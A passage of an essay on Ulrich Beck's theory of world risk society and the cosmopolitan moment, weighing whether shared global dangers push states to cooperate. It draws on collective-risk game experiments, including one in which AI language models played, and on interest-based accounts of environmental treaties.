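# World Risk Society and the Cosmopolitan Moment in Global Technology Governance

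## What Beck meant by world risk society and the cosmopolitan moment

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) used the term "world risk society" for a world in which modern industry and technology produce hazards that cross borders and that no state can control alone. Climate change was his usual example, but he also included nuclear accidents, financial crashes and transnational terrorism. Beck thought that when enough people recognise such a hazard, governments and publics that would rather ignore each other have a reason to deal with each other, and for a while they may agree to things that ordinary politics rules out. He called this opening the cosmopolitan moment. He used "cosmopolitan" to describe people connected by a shared danger they did not choose and cannot escape, rather than the philosophical ideal that all human beings belong to one moral community.

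Beck, who taught in Munich and London, worked on the argument for decades, in books and lectures that reuse whole pages from one another. Because of this repetition, readers can compare the sentences he changed from one lecture to the next and see where he strengthened or weakened a claim.

### From risk society to world risk society

Beck's later work rests on his argument in *Risk Society* (1986) that late modern societies were moving from the distribution of wealth to the distribution of risk. He named two conditions for this shift. Productivity, law and the welfare state must have reduced real material need, and industry's success in expanding its productive power must have created hazards on a scale unknown to earlier societies.

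Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, the text of his Hobhouse Memorial Lecture at the London School of Economics, gives the coolants known as CFCs as an example. When chemists invented them, nobody could even suspect that they would harm the atmosphere. Some forty-five years went by before two other chemists, Rowland and Molina, put forward the hypothesis in 1974 that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. (Beck runs ozone loss and global warming together here, though they are largely separate problems. The example survives the muddle.)

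In a July 2010 conversation published in *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011), Beck described insurance as industrial society's key answer to older kinds of accident. People once told a factory worker with an injured arm that he must have made a mistake himself, and insurance turned that moral quarrel into a technical matter. Insurance works only where someone can estimate the odds and pay for the damage. In *We Do Not Live in an Age of Cosmopolitanism*, Beck (2014) sorts future dangers into three groups. Threats come from outside society, from nature or God. Risks in the narrow sense follow from human decisions, but actuaries can calculate their probability and insurers can cover them. Manufactured uncertainties also follow from human decisions, but nobody can calculate them and no individual can avoid them. Despite their name, Beck's "global risks" belong to this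 third group.

Beck called the rules for deciding which uncertainties count the "relations of definition", after Marx's relations of production. They determine who is responsible for showing that a product is dangerous, what counts as proof, and who compensates whom. In *World at Risk*, the text of a lecture he gave in Seoul in March 2008, Beck stresses how unequal these relations are, since those who take the risky decisions and profit from them can often export the danger to poor countries or future generations. Blame is also hard to assign, because business, science and politics produce these hazards jointly and each can point to the others. Beck calls this "organized irresponsibility" in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*. This less hopeful side of his work matters for any treaty, because the states that produce a hazard often have the most say over whether it counts as one.

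The 1986 book considered only one kind of country. Beck later admitted that he had generalised from his own society to society as such, a habit he called methodological nationalism, which means treating the nation-state as the natural container of social life. *World Risk Society* (1999) extended the argument to the whole world, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he added terrorism to the environmental and financial hazards. By the time of the Hobhouse lecture and the book *World at Risk* (2007, in English 2009), he was also asking what good might come of these risks. Heike Egner, a geographer who took part in the 2010 conversation, found the early book anxious and the later writing optimistic. The Hobhouse lecture also mentions artificial intelligence in passing. Beck feared that, combined with genetic modification and communications technology, it would undermine the state's monopoly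 of force unless governments soon took effective global measures.

### Risk, catastrophe and staging

Beck distinguishes a catastrophe, which is an event, from a risk, which is the expectation of one. Once a terrorist attack has happened, it is no longer a risk in this sense, and the risk is now that of another attack, a war or the loss of civil liberties. His argument therefore does not depend on whether a society is objectively safer than earlier ones, because people who expect disaster feel compelled to act either way.

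Nobody can see the climate of the next century, so scientists have to model it, journalists have to picture it and politicians have to speak of it as pressing. Beck called this public presentation of a future catastrophe as real "staging". In the Hobhouse lecture he had said that risks are "nothing at all" without visual techniques, symbolic forms and mass media, and when he reused the sentence in *Risk Society's 'Cosmopolitan Moment'* (Beck, 2008), he added staging to the list. Egner explains that he did not mean deliberate fraud, though the term sounds like an accusation of fakery. When she asked him whether people live in a risky world mainly because he had "staged" one by inventing the notion of risk society, he paused for a long time and then partly agreed.

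Beck illustrates staging with the Australian election of late 2007. Few voters had directly experienced climate change, he told his Seoul audience. They knew of it through scientists, politicians and the media, but he holds that this anticipated future could still mobilise them. He does not show how much climate change affected the vote.

Beck never fully reconciles his theory with his examples. He warns in 2008 that the anticipation of catastrophe has political effects and the catastrophe itself does not, yet most of his cases are disasters that had already happened. He comes closest to reconciling the two in the Seoul lecture, where he says that the shared expectation grows out of an actual catastrophe that people across the world have watched on their screens. The sequence would then be a disaster, worldwide coverage, a general belief that it can happen again, and pressure to prevent the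 next one.

### What makes a risk global

Beck distinguishes global risks by three features, which he repeats almost word for word from 2006 on. His wording is inconsistent in one respect, attributing the features to "perceptions" of global risk in the Hobhouse lecture and to the risks themselves in Seoul. He probably meant both, since he denies that the two can be cleanly separated.

The first feature is delocalization, which means that causes and consequences are not confined to one place. Beck extends the point to time and to people. Climate change crosses borders. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for so long that nobody can reliably say when its effects will end. In a financial crisis, so many decisions and people are involved that nobody can say with confidence who harmed whom.

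Incalculability means that no one can assign a probability to an outcome, and more data may not change that. Beck draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there is no scientific basis for putting a probability on the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead. A political example is the 2003 Iraq War. Its backers fought at least partly to keep weapons of mass destruction from reaching terrorists, without being able to know whether that would happen. Beck points out that doing nothing would also have rested on ignorance, because terrorists might have obtained the weapons while everyone waited for evidence. Governments in this position have to act on suspicion and imagination as well as science, and Beck worries about what they will do with that freedom.

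Finally, a risk is non-compensable if no later payment can make up for the harm. Once the climate has changed irreversibly, for example, it is too late. Following the French scholar François Ewald, Beck says that precaution through prevention then replaces the logic of compensation. His other examples change with current events. In 2006 he names irreversible interventions in human genetics and terrorists with weapons of mass destruction; in late 2008 he replaces genetics with the collapse of the global financial system. Financial collapse fits the definition less well than climate change, because governments can cover at least some of the losses and were doing so when he spoke. Beck's answer, from his remarks on the Asian crisis of the 1990s, is that nobody can compensate the millions of people a crash leaves unemployed and poor.

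### The six components

People who meet risk everywhere can deny it, turn apathetic or change. Beck calls the last of these responses the cosmopolitan moment. In the Hobhouse lecture he divides it into six components, expressly to answer the suspicion that the idea is wishful thinking.

Beck uses the term "involuntary enlightenment" for the way a disaster teaches people something about their society that they did not set out to learn. His model is Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005. Within days, television showed America and the world a poverty, largely along racial lines, that no party, movement or sociologist had managed to put before them. If disasters teach in this way, one would expect neglected victims to enter the news and then the political agenda. Beck concedes that the lesson is selective. Donors gave on an unprecedented scale after the Indian Ocean tsunami,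 but politicians and media still discussed the victims by nationality, and other disasters got little or no coverage in the West.

*Enforced communication across borders.* A publicly recognised danger makes strangers and opponents talk, because it imposes burdens on parties who would rather refuse them. Beck takes from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that a public forms around the consequences of decisions, and rarely around the decisions themselves. His own examples, a power plant whose neighbours protest and an oil field watched by international campaign groups, are domestic or corporate. The equivalent between states would be talks among governments that otherwise avoid each other. In the 2008 text, Beck contrasts such enforced communication with the reasoned public debate that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas describes, and remarks that images of catastrophe "do not produce cool heads".

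*Political catharsis.* The sign of this component would be improved relations between enemies after a shared shock. Beck says that two earthquakes at the end of the twentieth century reconciled Greece and Turkey after 180 years of feuding, and he also cites the peace in Banda Aceh after the tsunami and the opening of the border in Kashmir. All of these began with earthquakes, though, which Beck himself classes as threats from outside society rather than manufactured uncertainties. The component may be sound, but its evidence comes from the wrong class of hazard. Beck also grants that shock can lead to irrationality, and gives the "war on terror" as an example.

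Beck's heading is "enforced cosmopolitanism," but the passage under it defines "enforced cosmopolitanization," which is the better term because it names a process. Global risks "activate and connect actors across borders" who want nothing to do with one another. Immanuel Kant treated cosmopolitanism as a task people ought to take on, whereas Beck describes something that happens to them. An example would be health ministries that share data on a virus while their governments insult each other. The ministries can cooperate without liking each other or sharing values.

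Beck sees the Chernobyl reactor disaster, the Asian financial crisis, the attacks of 11 September and Katrina as similar wake-up calls where governments fail. After each, people around the world argued over whether events had refuted the idea of the minimal state. A demand for more public regulation and protection is the sign of such a wake-up call. He says Katrina reopened the question of what government is for even in the United States, where many people are sceptical of the state. Those who rejected a larger role for the state expected individuals to provide for themselves against hardship and catastrophe, but they made an exception for military security and stressed the need to expand the armed forces.

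Beck calls the possibility of alternative government the decisive question. He starts from the premises that no nation can cope with its problems alone and that politics can win back some of the power it has lost to mobile capital. He thinks global risks help politics do this because investors visibly contribute to the hazards and lose authority, while states and civic movements gain a new source of legitimacy. States would decide jointly, in networks that also include campaign groups, international bodies and companies. In his Seoul lecture, he gives the European Union as the historical example.

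Attention, talk and sympathy are the components of the cosmopolitan moment that require little of governments, and Beck gives vivid examples of them. For new institutions, which require much more, his Hobhouse lecture provides only an outline and a reference to another of his books, and he warns that the outcome of the struggle is completely open.

### Three theses under one name

The cosmopolitan moment is a difficult idea partly because the phrase covers different kinds of claims. Beck himself says it can be understood in a descriptive and a normative sense. He also often makes a prediction that falls between the two, but he never labels it as one.

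The descriptive thesis holds that shared dangers already tie people and states together. Cosmopolitanism in this sense is "a condition, not a choice". The Harvard Crimson's *German Sociology Professor Discusses Global Warming* (2008), a student's report on Beck's Harvard lecture of November 2008, has him defining the cosmopolitan moment more narrowly, as a time when risks are so extreme that normality and emergency overlap and conditions are ripe for collaboration. In the printed text, the overlap is a feature of world risk society in general, and the moment means that nobody can any longer exclude the distant stranger from their own affairs. The "moment" is therefore partly a lasting condition. Testing the descriptive thesis requires tracing where emissions, fallout, debts or viruses go, and a government's refusal to cooperate does not disprove it.

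Beck's predictive thesis is that states will cooperate under such conditions, but he states it with very different strengths. In Seoul he calls national isolation "condemned to failure". In the 2008 text he imagines states with sharply conflicting interests making binding financial decisions together under sudden urgency, which is about the strongest form he gives the thesis. But in the same text he writes that perceived risks can create a community of fate "at least for a global moment in time", and he says of a possible international constitution for dealing with global risks, "Of course, this may not happen." The moment is short because of staging. The legitimacy of common action depends on media coverage, so it lasts as long as the coverage does.

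The normative thesis is that states ought to cooperate on fair terms. Beck asks for a law of global risk that gives people who suffer the side effects of a decision a say in making it, wherever they live. When a powerful country's decisions endanger vulnerable foreigners, he wants that country to put their interests above even those of its own citizens. One can accept this thesis and still think the prediction false, or accept the prediction and find the resulting bargains unjust.

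Treaties and summits are evidence only for or against Beck's predictive thesis. He supports that thesis with history. In the 2008 text, he treats the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War as an earlier cosmopolitan moment, because the fear of annihilation led hostile blocs to cooperate in new ways. He also suggests how rules can follow. People sometimes discover a norm when something happens that they find they cannot accept, whereas lawyers tend to assume that a norm must exist before anyone can break it. His main example is the human rights law that followed the Holocaust, and he built his last book around the same idea.

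### Cosmopolitan realpolitik and "cooperate or fail"

Beck argued that even a government that cares only for its own country has reason to cooperate with others, a position he called cosmopolitan realpolitik. Realpolitik is the pursuit of national interest without regard to ideals, and its usual maxim is that a state should pursue national interests by national means. Beck thought states should pursue those interests through cooperation instead. If no state can master its problems alone, a state can regain the ability to act by accepting what he called golden handcuffs, a dense web of mutual dependence. He thought cooperation makes national sovereignty possible and denied the reverse, telling his listeners in Seoul that "National sovereignty does not make cooperation possible".

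Beck sets out the doctrine in five principles. First, no nation can master its problems alone. Second, governments that pursue purely national strategies lose, because both effectiveness and legitimacy depend on cooperation. Third, international organisations change national interests as well as combining them, so that states come to see gains they could not have had separately. Fourth, military power needs the consent of others to be legitimate, which is why he thought the United Nations gained credibility by refusing to endorse the American war in Iraq. Fifth, acting alone is expensive, since states that share responsibility also share the costs. The fifth principle is most likely to persuade a finance ministry, though it assumes that states can agree on how to divide the costs.

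Beck's fullest example is SARS, a lethal respiratory disease that broke out in China. The Chinese government at first played down and concealed the outbreak to keep public order. This alarmed the rest of the world, and concealment stopped working as the virus spread across borders. Doctors in Hong Kong and other Asian cities worked with the World Health Organization and the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta. Researchers developed diagnostic tests on one side of the world, and clinicians tried them out on the other. Beijing eventually gave way and accepted international rules for managing the disease. Beck concludes that states could solve a local problem only by setting local autonomy aside. He adds that authoritarian governments used the fight against the disease to strengthen their own legitimacy, with little public protest over civil rights. SARS is good evidence for the predictive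 thesis because the government that had hidden the danger changed its conduct. But it is also an easy case for the thesis, because the disease was quickly harming China itself.

By 2010 Beck had reduced the doctrine to a slogan. "You have to cooperate or fail, because it is a global issue", he says in the conversation that Culver and colleagues published. This is consistent both with states signing a treaty and with states quarrelling and suffering for it. It predicts cooperation only if we also assume that governments see the failure coming, believe it will hit them, and can settle who pays. Beck relies on staged anticipation to make them see it coming. He acknowledges the problem of payment in the Seoul lecture, where he says that his optimistic construction "could easily collapse under its own weight", since today's generation would bear the costs of climate policy while its distant descendants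 would enjoy the benefits. He adds that the United States would have to pay gigantic sums to China, a rival preparing to overtake it. Cosmopolitan realpolitik, he says, is less attractive to superpowers, which believe in autonomy, than to European states, which are used to depending on one another.

### The crash of 2008

Beck applied his theory to events as they happened. The organiser's notice for his Harvard lecture of 12 November 2008, the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Risk Society's Cosmopolitan Moment* (2008), gave the subject as climate change. The printed version, whose wording closely matches the newspaper's quotations, opens with the banks. Beck had rebuilt his stock lecture around the financial crisis, and he said that bankers who had preached the free market were now demanding, "with the fanaticism of the converted", that the state cover their losses.

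Beck applied several of the six components to the financial crisis. The crash brought enlightenment by exposing banking practices to a world public, which no sociologist could have done. The wake-up call was the almost overnight collapse of the belief that markets regulate themselves. Enforced cosmopolitanization showed in how fast the damage spread from the United States and western Europe, where the crisis began, to countries that had done little or nothing to cause it. Hungary, Ukraine and Pakistan urgently needed help from the International Monetary Fund. For alternative government, Beck called for global regulation, a European economics minister beside the central bank, and new rules, made with China, India, South America and Russia, that would bind everyone.

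Near the end of that part of the lecture, Beck briefly reports that "the facts tell a different story". European governments had partly nationalised some of their large banks. Each had done what it judged best for itself, talking with the others but not really coordinating with them. Beck does not revise the theory in response, though he could have pointed out that he had partly foreseen this. In Seoul, seven months earlier, he had distinguished environmental risks, which "spontaneously generate a global dynamic", from financial ones, which people at first treat as the problem of particular persons and countries. That distinction makes the theory more precise but also less sweeping, because it implies that countries may still respond nationally to a danger that is global and widely feared.

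Beck's listeners at Harvard admired the lecture, but according to The Harvard Crimson, panellists repeatedly asked whether cosmopolitan moments would really lead to the action he described. Peter Hall, a research fellow at the Kennedy School, thought that "intense conflict" over who should bear the cost of dealing with climate change might significantly delay international action.

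## Why shared danger might or might not force states to cooperate

Beck's prediction that global risks push states into cooperation depends on four steps. People must recognise a danger, and enough of them must become alarmed for politicians to notice. Governments must then conclude that they cannot protect their countries alone. Finally, they must accept binding limits that they would otherwise have refused. Beck only sketched the last step, and he recognised that his account was incomplete. In *The Cosmopolitan Society and its Enemies*, Beck (2002) observes that people everywhere can now imagine a shared future of crisis, but that this awareness "does not incorporate forms of action". Politics, science and law still work with forms inherited from the past.

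### Recognition, alarm and acting alone

People can perceive different risks in the same disaster. Egner, in *Enforced Cosmopolitanization and the Staging of Risks*, uses the example of the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011. Germany turned sharply against nuclear power afterwards, while Sweden, France, the United States and even Japan took milder positions. If these rich industrial countries could not agree on whether nuclear power was an acceptable risk, a wider range of countries seems even less likely to agree.

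Alarm does not always become political. In the collection by Culver and colleagues, the historian Gijs Mom names two responses to danger that Beck leaves out. People can harden themselves to it or enjoy it, as fast drivers and climbers do. Diana Mincyte, another contributor, recalls that Eastern Europeans after socialism worried about polluted water, berries from the Chernobyl zone and clothes made with poisonous chemicals, but said much less about why jobs, social security and environmental protection were disappearing. Their fear made them more careful about what they bought but did not lead them to challenge the new economic order.

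Shocks do not reliably bring people together either. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments in which an outside shock hits a group that shares a resource or a common fund, and nearly all of them found less cooperation. The one exception involved two groups facing each other in a social dilemma. That setup may be closer to the situation of states, but one experiment is weak evidence for Beck's idea that catastrophe reconciles enemies.

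Some countries also reach the third step, the discovery that acting alone fails, much sooner than others. Lawrence Culver points out that Bavaria was already planning for changes in rainfall, snowmelt and river flow, with resources that Bangladesh lacks and that would hardly help small island states, which may disappear entirely. A rich state can buy partial protection without anyone's help, so Bangladesh faces the choice to "cooperate or fail" well before Bavaria does.

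### A game with forty euros

Even if every government recognises the danger and knows it cannot cope alone, each may still prefer to let the others provide the protection. Free riding, which means benefiting from protection without contributing to it, is the main reason the last step of the chain can fail even when the first three hold.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) turned the problem into a game with real money in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players receive 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the account holds at least 120 euros at the end, all six keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with a probability they know from the start. The researchers ran ten groups at each of three levels of risk.

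| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | Left after paying a fair share (20 euros), group succeeds | Expected amount left after paying nothing, group fails | Groups that reached 120 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9 | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| *p* = 0.1 | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |

The low-risk result is easy to explain, because at *p* = 0.1 the protection costs more than it is worth. At *p* = 0.5, paying and not paying leave the group equally well off on average. The result at *p* = 0.9 is harder to explain, because half the groups still narrowly missed the target even though everyone would have gained by paying.

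Each player's best choice depends on how much the other five contribute. If the others have put in 100 euros in total, a player who adds the missing 20 keeps 20, while one who refuses can expect to keep 4. If they have already put in 120, a player who refuses keeps the full 40. If they have put in only 60, even the player's entire 40 euros would leave the group short of 120, and someone who pays 20 anyway can expect to keep 2 instead of 4. A high risk of loss therefore makes paying worthwhile only for players who expect the others to pay as well.

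Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had AI language models play the same game and worked out its equilibria, the outcomes from which no player can gain by changing course alone. For any risk *p* below 1, only two kinds are possible. In the first, everyone pays nothing, which is an equilibrium at every level of risk, including 0.9. In the second, the group pays exactly 120 euros and nobody pays more than *p* × 40. Six payments at that ceiling must add up to at least 120, so success can be an equilibrium only if *p* is at least one half. Beck's slogan describes the game at high risk quite well, but it doesn't predict which of the two outcomes the players will reach.

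The same formula implies that fear can sustain a very unfair bargain. At *p* = 0.9 the ceiling is 36 euros a head, so three players could pay 30 euros each and the other three 10 each, and none of the six would gain by backing out. Even those who pay 30 keep 10 euros, whereas backing out would leave them an expected 4. Huynh and colleagues also prove that whoever pays less than another player in the same group ends up with more than that player, whether or not the group succeeds. A government that worries about its standing against a rival therefore has a reason to hold back, even if paying would leave it better off in absolute terms.

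Communication helps with part of this problem. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three poor players pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. Once the players could choose, the rich went on paying much less. Groups avoided catastrophe far more often when players could make non-binding announcements of what they intended to give. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar benefit, even in culturally mixed groups. Messages helped willing players keep cooperating when the group had fallen behind, but did not move free riders. This gives some support to Beck's view that enforced communication matters, though it works on people who were already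 ready to cooperate.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew that 120 euros would avert disaster, but governments rarely have such a figure. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) distinguished uncertainty about how much damage a catastrophe will do from uncertainty about the threshold, the amount of effort needed to prevent it. Uncertainty about the damage did little harm to cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold. Players who know the threshold can each see that the group will fail without their contribution. If they don't know it, any one player who gives a little less makes disaster only slightly more likely, so free riding becomes attractive again.

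In a further experiment in 2014, which Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how precisely players need to know the threshold for avoiding catastrophe. Groups of ten played a single round. When the players knew that they needed 150 poker chips in the common pool, 80 per cent of groups avoided catastrophe. No group did when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, or when the range was narrowed to 135–165 or 140–160. When the range was 145–155, 40 per cent of groups succeeded.

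Hurlstone and colleagues repeated the comparison with 240 participants at the University of Western Australia, and added a warning about where the threshold lay. Their game followed Milinski's, with six players, 40 dollars each and ten rounds, except that a group that failed was certain to lose 90 per cent of its remaining money. Players could also propose a group target and pledge a personal contribution, but neither was binding. Nine of ten groups reached a known threshold of 120 dollars. When the threshold could be anything from 0 to 240, only three of ten groups paid in 120, its average value. Other groups started with that range and learned halfway through that it had narrowed. Narrowing it to between 84 and 156 made almost no difference, with four groups in ten reaching 120. Narrowing it to between 108 and 132 clearly raised payments in the second half, and seven groups in ten reached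 120, although with so few groups the improvement over three in ten was not statistically significant. Even with this more precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the 22 dollars a head that would have guaranteed their safety.

Beck says that nobody can calculate global risks, and that this is one of the things that force people to cooperate. In the laboratory, the effect depends on what people cannot calculate, and they cooperate less when they do not know the threshold. Hurlstone's players even knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely, which is more than governments know about most of the hazards on Beck's list. So the incalculability that makes a risk "global" in Beck's sense may also make people less likely to contribute to preventing it.

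Still, groups in the uncertain game paid in about 101 dollars each, compared with the roughly 11 expected if players acted purely out of self-interest. Hurlstone and colleagues also report earlier work in which people cooperated more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold. People in these games respond to a vague danger, but not enough. They tend to propose more than they pledge and pledge more than they pay, and governments might do the same.

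Beck's idea of staging suggests a partial remedy. If nobody can discover the threshold, governments can agree on a number and act as though it were the threshold. Climate agreements use two degrees of warming in this way, though Hurlstone and colleagues stress that there is no scientific view that dangerous change begins exactly there. An agreed number deters free riding only while people believe in it, and others can work to undermine that belief. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which counts the spread of disruptive technologies such as AI among these dilemmas, calls misinformation an arguably more pressing source of threshold uncertainty than nature. A producer of a hazard may be able to prevent an agreement by casting doubt on where the danger begins, without having to prove that the hazard is harmless.

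These experiments differ from diplomacy in several ways. The players are students playing for forty dollars, they are equals, they cannot punish one another or sign contracts, and the game is over within the hour. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which conditions matter than about how often states will succeed.

### The rival explanation from interests

The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta offered a simpler account of why states support environmental rules. They argued that a state's support depends mainly on how badly the problem hurts it, which they call ecological vulnerability, and on how much reducing the pollution would cost relative to the size of its economy. They first published this account as *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), then restated it and answered critics in *National Self-interest*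 (2002).

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta classify countries by how much damage they suffer and how much it would cost them to act. Pushers suffer badly and can act cheaply, so they will push for strict rules. Draggers suffer little and face high costs. Intermediates are torn because they face both high damage and high costs, while bystanders face little of either. A shared danger can therefore lead states to oppose each other as easily as to cooperate.

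Beck's cosmopolitan realpolitik is also an argument from interest, so he disagrees with Sprinz and Vaahtoranta less than it first appears. He expects a global risk to align states' interests, whereas they think those interests will differ for as long as damage and costs differ between states. Beck also credits international institutions with changing what states want, while Sprinz and Vaahtoranta regard them as tools that states set up for their own purposes.

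The theory's record is mixed. It largely predicted which countries would support protecting the ozone layer. On acid rain in Europe, it explained the pushers well, but the other three groups mostly did not act, whatever their costs and damage. Rowlands (1995) applied it to the climate policies of 24 countries and found that 11 behaved as predicted. Random guessing among his three types of country would have got about eight right, so this is a modest success at best. Kawashima (1997) interviewed experts on five industrial countries and found concern about harm and cost, as the theory predicts, but also other motives. Political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan pushed for emissions cuts regardless of the evidence of harm or the expense. Britain responded to pressure within the European Union, and Japan wanted an active role in the world.

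West Germany's change of policy on acid rain shows how hard it can be to tell the two theories apart. The government changed course in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged. Beck could rightly point out that recognizing a danger moved a state, but the case also fits Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's account, because the damage was in Germany itself. They accept that perception matters, and add that a country's position can shift when its people come to see the risk differently, even if nothing in the environment has changed. Their account is compatible with Beck's first two steps, but not with the idea that those steps lead every state to the same position.

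Their account is also limited because it treats a government as a single calculating actor. The 1994 article itself mentions a counterexample. Britain's Department of the Environment was willing to sign the European protocol on sulphur emissions, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. The country's forests and power stations were the same for both, so they can't explain the disagreement.

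Draggers provide the most useful test of Beck's explanation. A dragger may join an agreement because a new technology has cut its costs, because other countries pay it to join, or because its companies hope to sell the remedy. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found signs of this commercial motive in both of their cases. None of these reasons requires the dragger to become more afraid. Beck's explanation becomes more plausible if a dragger joins while its costs stay high and nobody compensates it.

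### Europe, power and social position

Egner's deeper objection is to the word "fail". Many people, groups and states do not accept the goal of limiting warming to two degrees, so they will not regard missing it as a failure. She asks who has the authority to decide what counts as failing, for whom and over what period. After spending time in Canada, Mexico and Russia, she doubts that a common understanding of problems and solutions exists, and calls "cooperate or fail" a "rather optimistic, if not naïve and limited western" idea. The publisher's summary of her essay restates this as a charge that the idea might be idealistic and Eurocentric. Agnes Kneitz, in the same collection, adds that several societies still find older dangers more urgent than those Beck writes about.

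Beck's 2002 essay responds to a related criticism, which associates cosmopolitanism with the Western elites of the colonial age. He replies that migrants live across borders as much as managers do. Haitian, Filipino and Indian immigrants in the United States support households overseas and join political struggles there, usually without having set out to become citizens of the world. He also concedes that a single cosmopolitanism for all humanity invites the accusation of imperialism, and that human rights can serve as an excuse for war, as he thought the Kosovo intervention had shown. He and Edgar Grande later edited a journal issue that included Asian scholars in the debate.

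This is a good defence of the claim that lives are entangled across borders, but it does not help much with Egner's question, because a Filipino nurse can support two households without agreeing with anyone on what climate policy should achieve. The theory is most European in its prediction, because Beck's model of states that gain by sharing sovereignty is the European Union.

Other critics think Beck loses sight of power. Cheryl Lousley objects to the language of force in "enforced cosmopolitanization" because she thinks it leaves no room for political choice, although some people clearly still have the power to produce and distribute risks. She wants social analysis to expose those who own the means of manufacturing global risk. Jong (2022), in *World Risk Society and Constructing Cosmopolitan Realities*, criticizes Beck's method, arguing that he tells sociologists to start from the facts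 but imposes general categories on them in advance. Covid-19 reached every society, but each responded according to its own institutions and circumstances, and these responses kept changing. Jong doubts that all of them were cosmopolitan. He proposes to complete Beck's theory with that of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who explained what people do by their position in particular fields of competition, such as politics, science or business.

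In the 2010 conversation, Beck said that power is an issue, but that social theory has spent too long studying how power reproduces itself. He argued that global risk disturbs the existing structure and opens what he called a meta-power game, in which neither the nation-state nor science is in charge any longer. That may describe public debate after a disaster, but it is less convincing about treaties, which only states can sign and which a few large producers can often block. Beck's 2002 essay suggests why they might. He argues that states compete for mobile investment and fear the withdrawal of investors more than their arrival. A government that regulates a dangerous industry alone therefore risks losing it to a neighbour, and may fear that loss more than the hazard.

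### Backlash as evidence

The most serious objection to Beck's theory is that it seems impossible to test, because any outcome can be read as confirming it. Cooperation between states is taken as evidence that the cosmopolitan process is at work, but so is a turn to nationalism and closed borders, which is explained as a reaction against that process.

Beck wrote his own account of backlash long before the recent nationalist successes. In his 2002 essay, he named three enemies of cosmopolitan society: nationalism, democratic authoritarianism and what he called globalism, which he tied to the triumph of the world market. He considered nationalism the chief remaining danger to political freedom. He argued that ethnic identities and divisions grow stronger as borders between nations and ethnic groups come down, because the weakening of the nation-state leaves room for movements that promise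 to restore what people have lost. He called this a dialectic of conflict between "cosmopolitanization and its enemies". He also warned of a cosmopolitan fallacy, the belief that people whose lives have opened to the world will come to feel responsible for it. He wrote that they won't necessarily do so, and that hardly anyone had properly asked how they might.

Beck's defenders can fairly reply that he never promised steady progress toward cooperation, and his theory deserves some credit for predicting the backlash. But to be useful, it would also have to predict when the backlash wins. Beck asks whether the transnational sphere will absorb the national one or the reverse, and leaves the question open.

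Beck's descriptive thesis is consistent with both cooperation and backlash, so the better test is his prediction that states will bind themselves. A nationalist reaction that blocks an agreement, or leads a country to leave one, counts against that prediction, even if Beck could explain the reaction afterwards.

### Three questions for every case

Governments can cooperate without giving anything up, so it helps to distinguish five marks of cooperation. Joint acknowledgement means that governments, including rivals, endorse the same description of a danger. A joint declaration that creates no legal duty is enough. Shared scientific assessment means that they accept a common body of experts as the starting point for talks, instead of each relying on its own. Checkable promises are those that an outsider could judge kept or broken, such as "cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from their 1980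 level" rather than "reduce the risk". Binding rules create a duty in international law. Costly change in conduct means that a state gives up something it would otherwise have done, or pays for something it would otherwise have left undone. In Milinski's game, this is money in the account, as opposed to a pledge.

The marks get roughly harder to meet in that order, but states do not have to meet them in sequence. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect some pushers to cut pollution without signing anything, and draggers to sign and then comply poorly or not at all. A binding promise can also require very little of a state. Britain objected to 1980 as the base year for the sulphur protocol because it would have met its obligations easily with a base year in the early 1970s.

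The order of events can help show whether danger caused states to cooperate. Beck's case is stronger if governments changed position after new evidence or a disaster and before the remedy became cheap. It is weaker if the agreement followed a new technology, a payment or a commercial opportunity, or if the same governments would have signed something similar anyway. In a study by Huynh and colleagues, four of the five AI models tested paid about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, but four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and the money could protect nothing. An observer who saw only the high-risk games would have credited the danger with cooperation it had not caused. Diplomats also hold summits and issue joint statements out of habit, including on many subjects that frighten nobody.

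The last question is whether the states that produce the hazard took part. In most of the experiments, every player adds equally to the danger and suffers equally from it. In the world, a few states may produce most of a hazard that threatens many others, so the signatories' share of the hazard matters much more than their number. When Huynh and colleagues mixed different models in one group, a single player who stopped contributing in the last round often made the group fail if the other members had each contributed exactly their share. Groups that had contributed extra could absorb the loss. An agreement without the main producers is in a worse position than either kind of group, because the missing share may be most of the total.

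## Ozone and Chernobyl: two hazards that led to treaties

Beck's "perfect example" of a danger nobody knew to look for was the coolants called CFCs. In 2006 he conflated their effect on ozone with climate change. In *Living in and coping with world risk society*, Beck (2011) instead described the harm as a worldwide rise in cancer, which is much closer to the science. He concludes that past experience leads people to anticipate the wrong risk, and CFCs fit this well. Chemists introduced them around 1930 to make refrigerators safer, because the older coolants were poisonous or flammable and CFCs were neither. But Beck's account stops at the warning of 1974 and leaves out the later ban by governments, which would help his argument most.

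### From a hypothesis to a treaty

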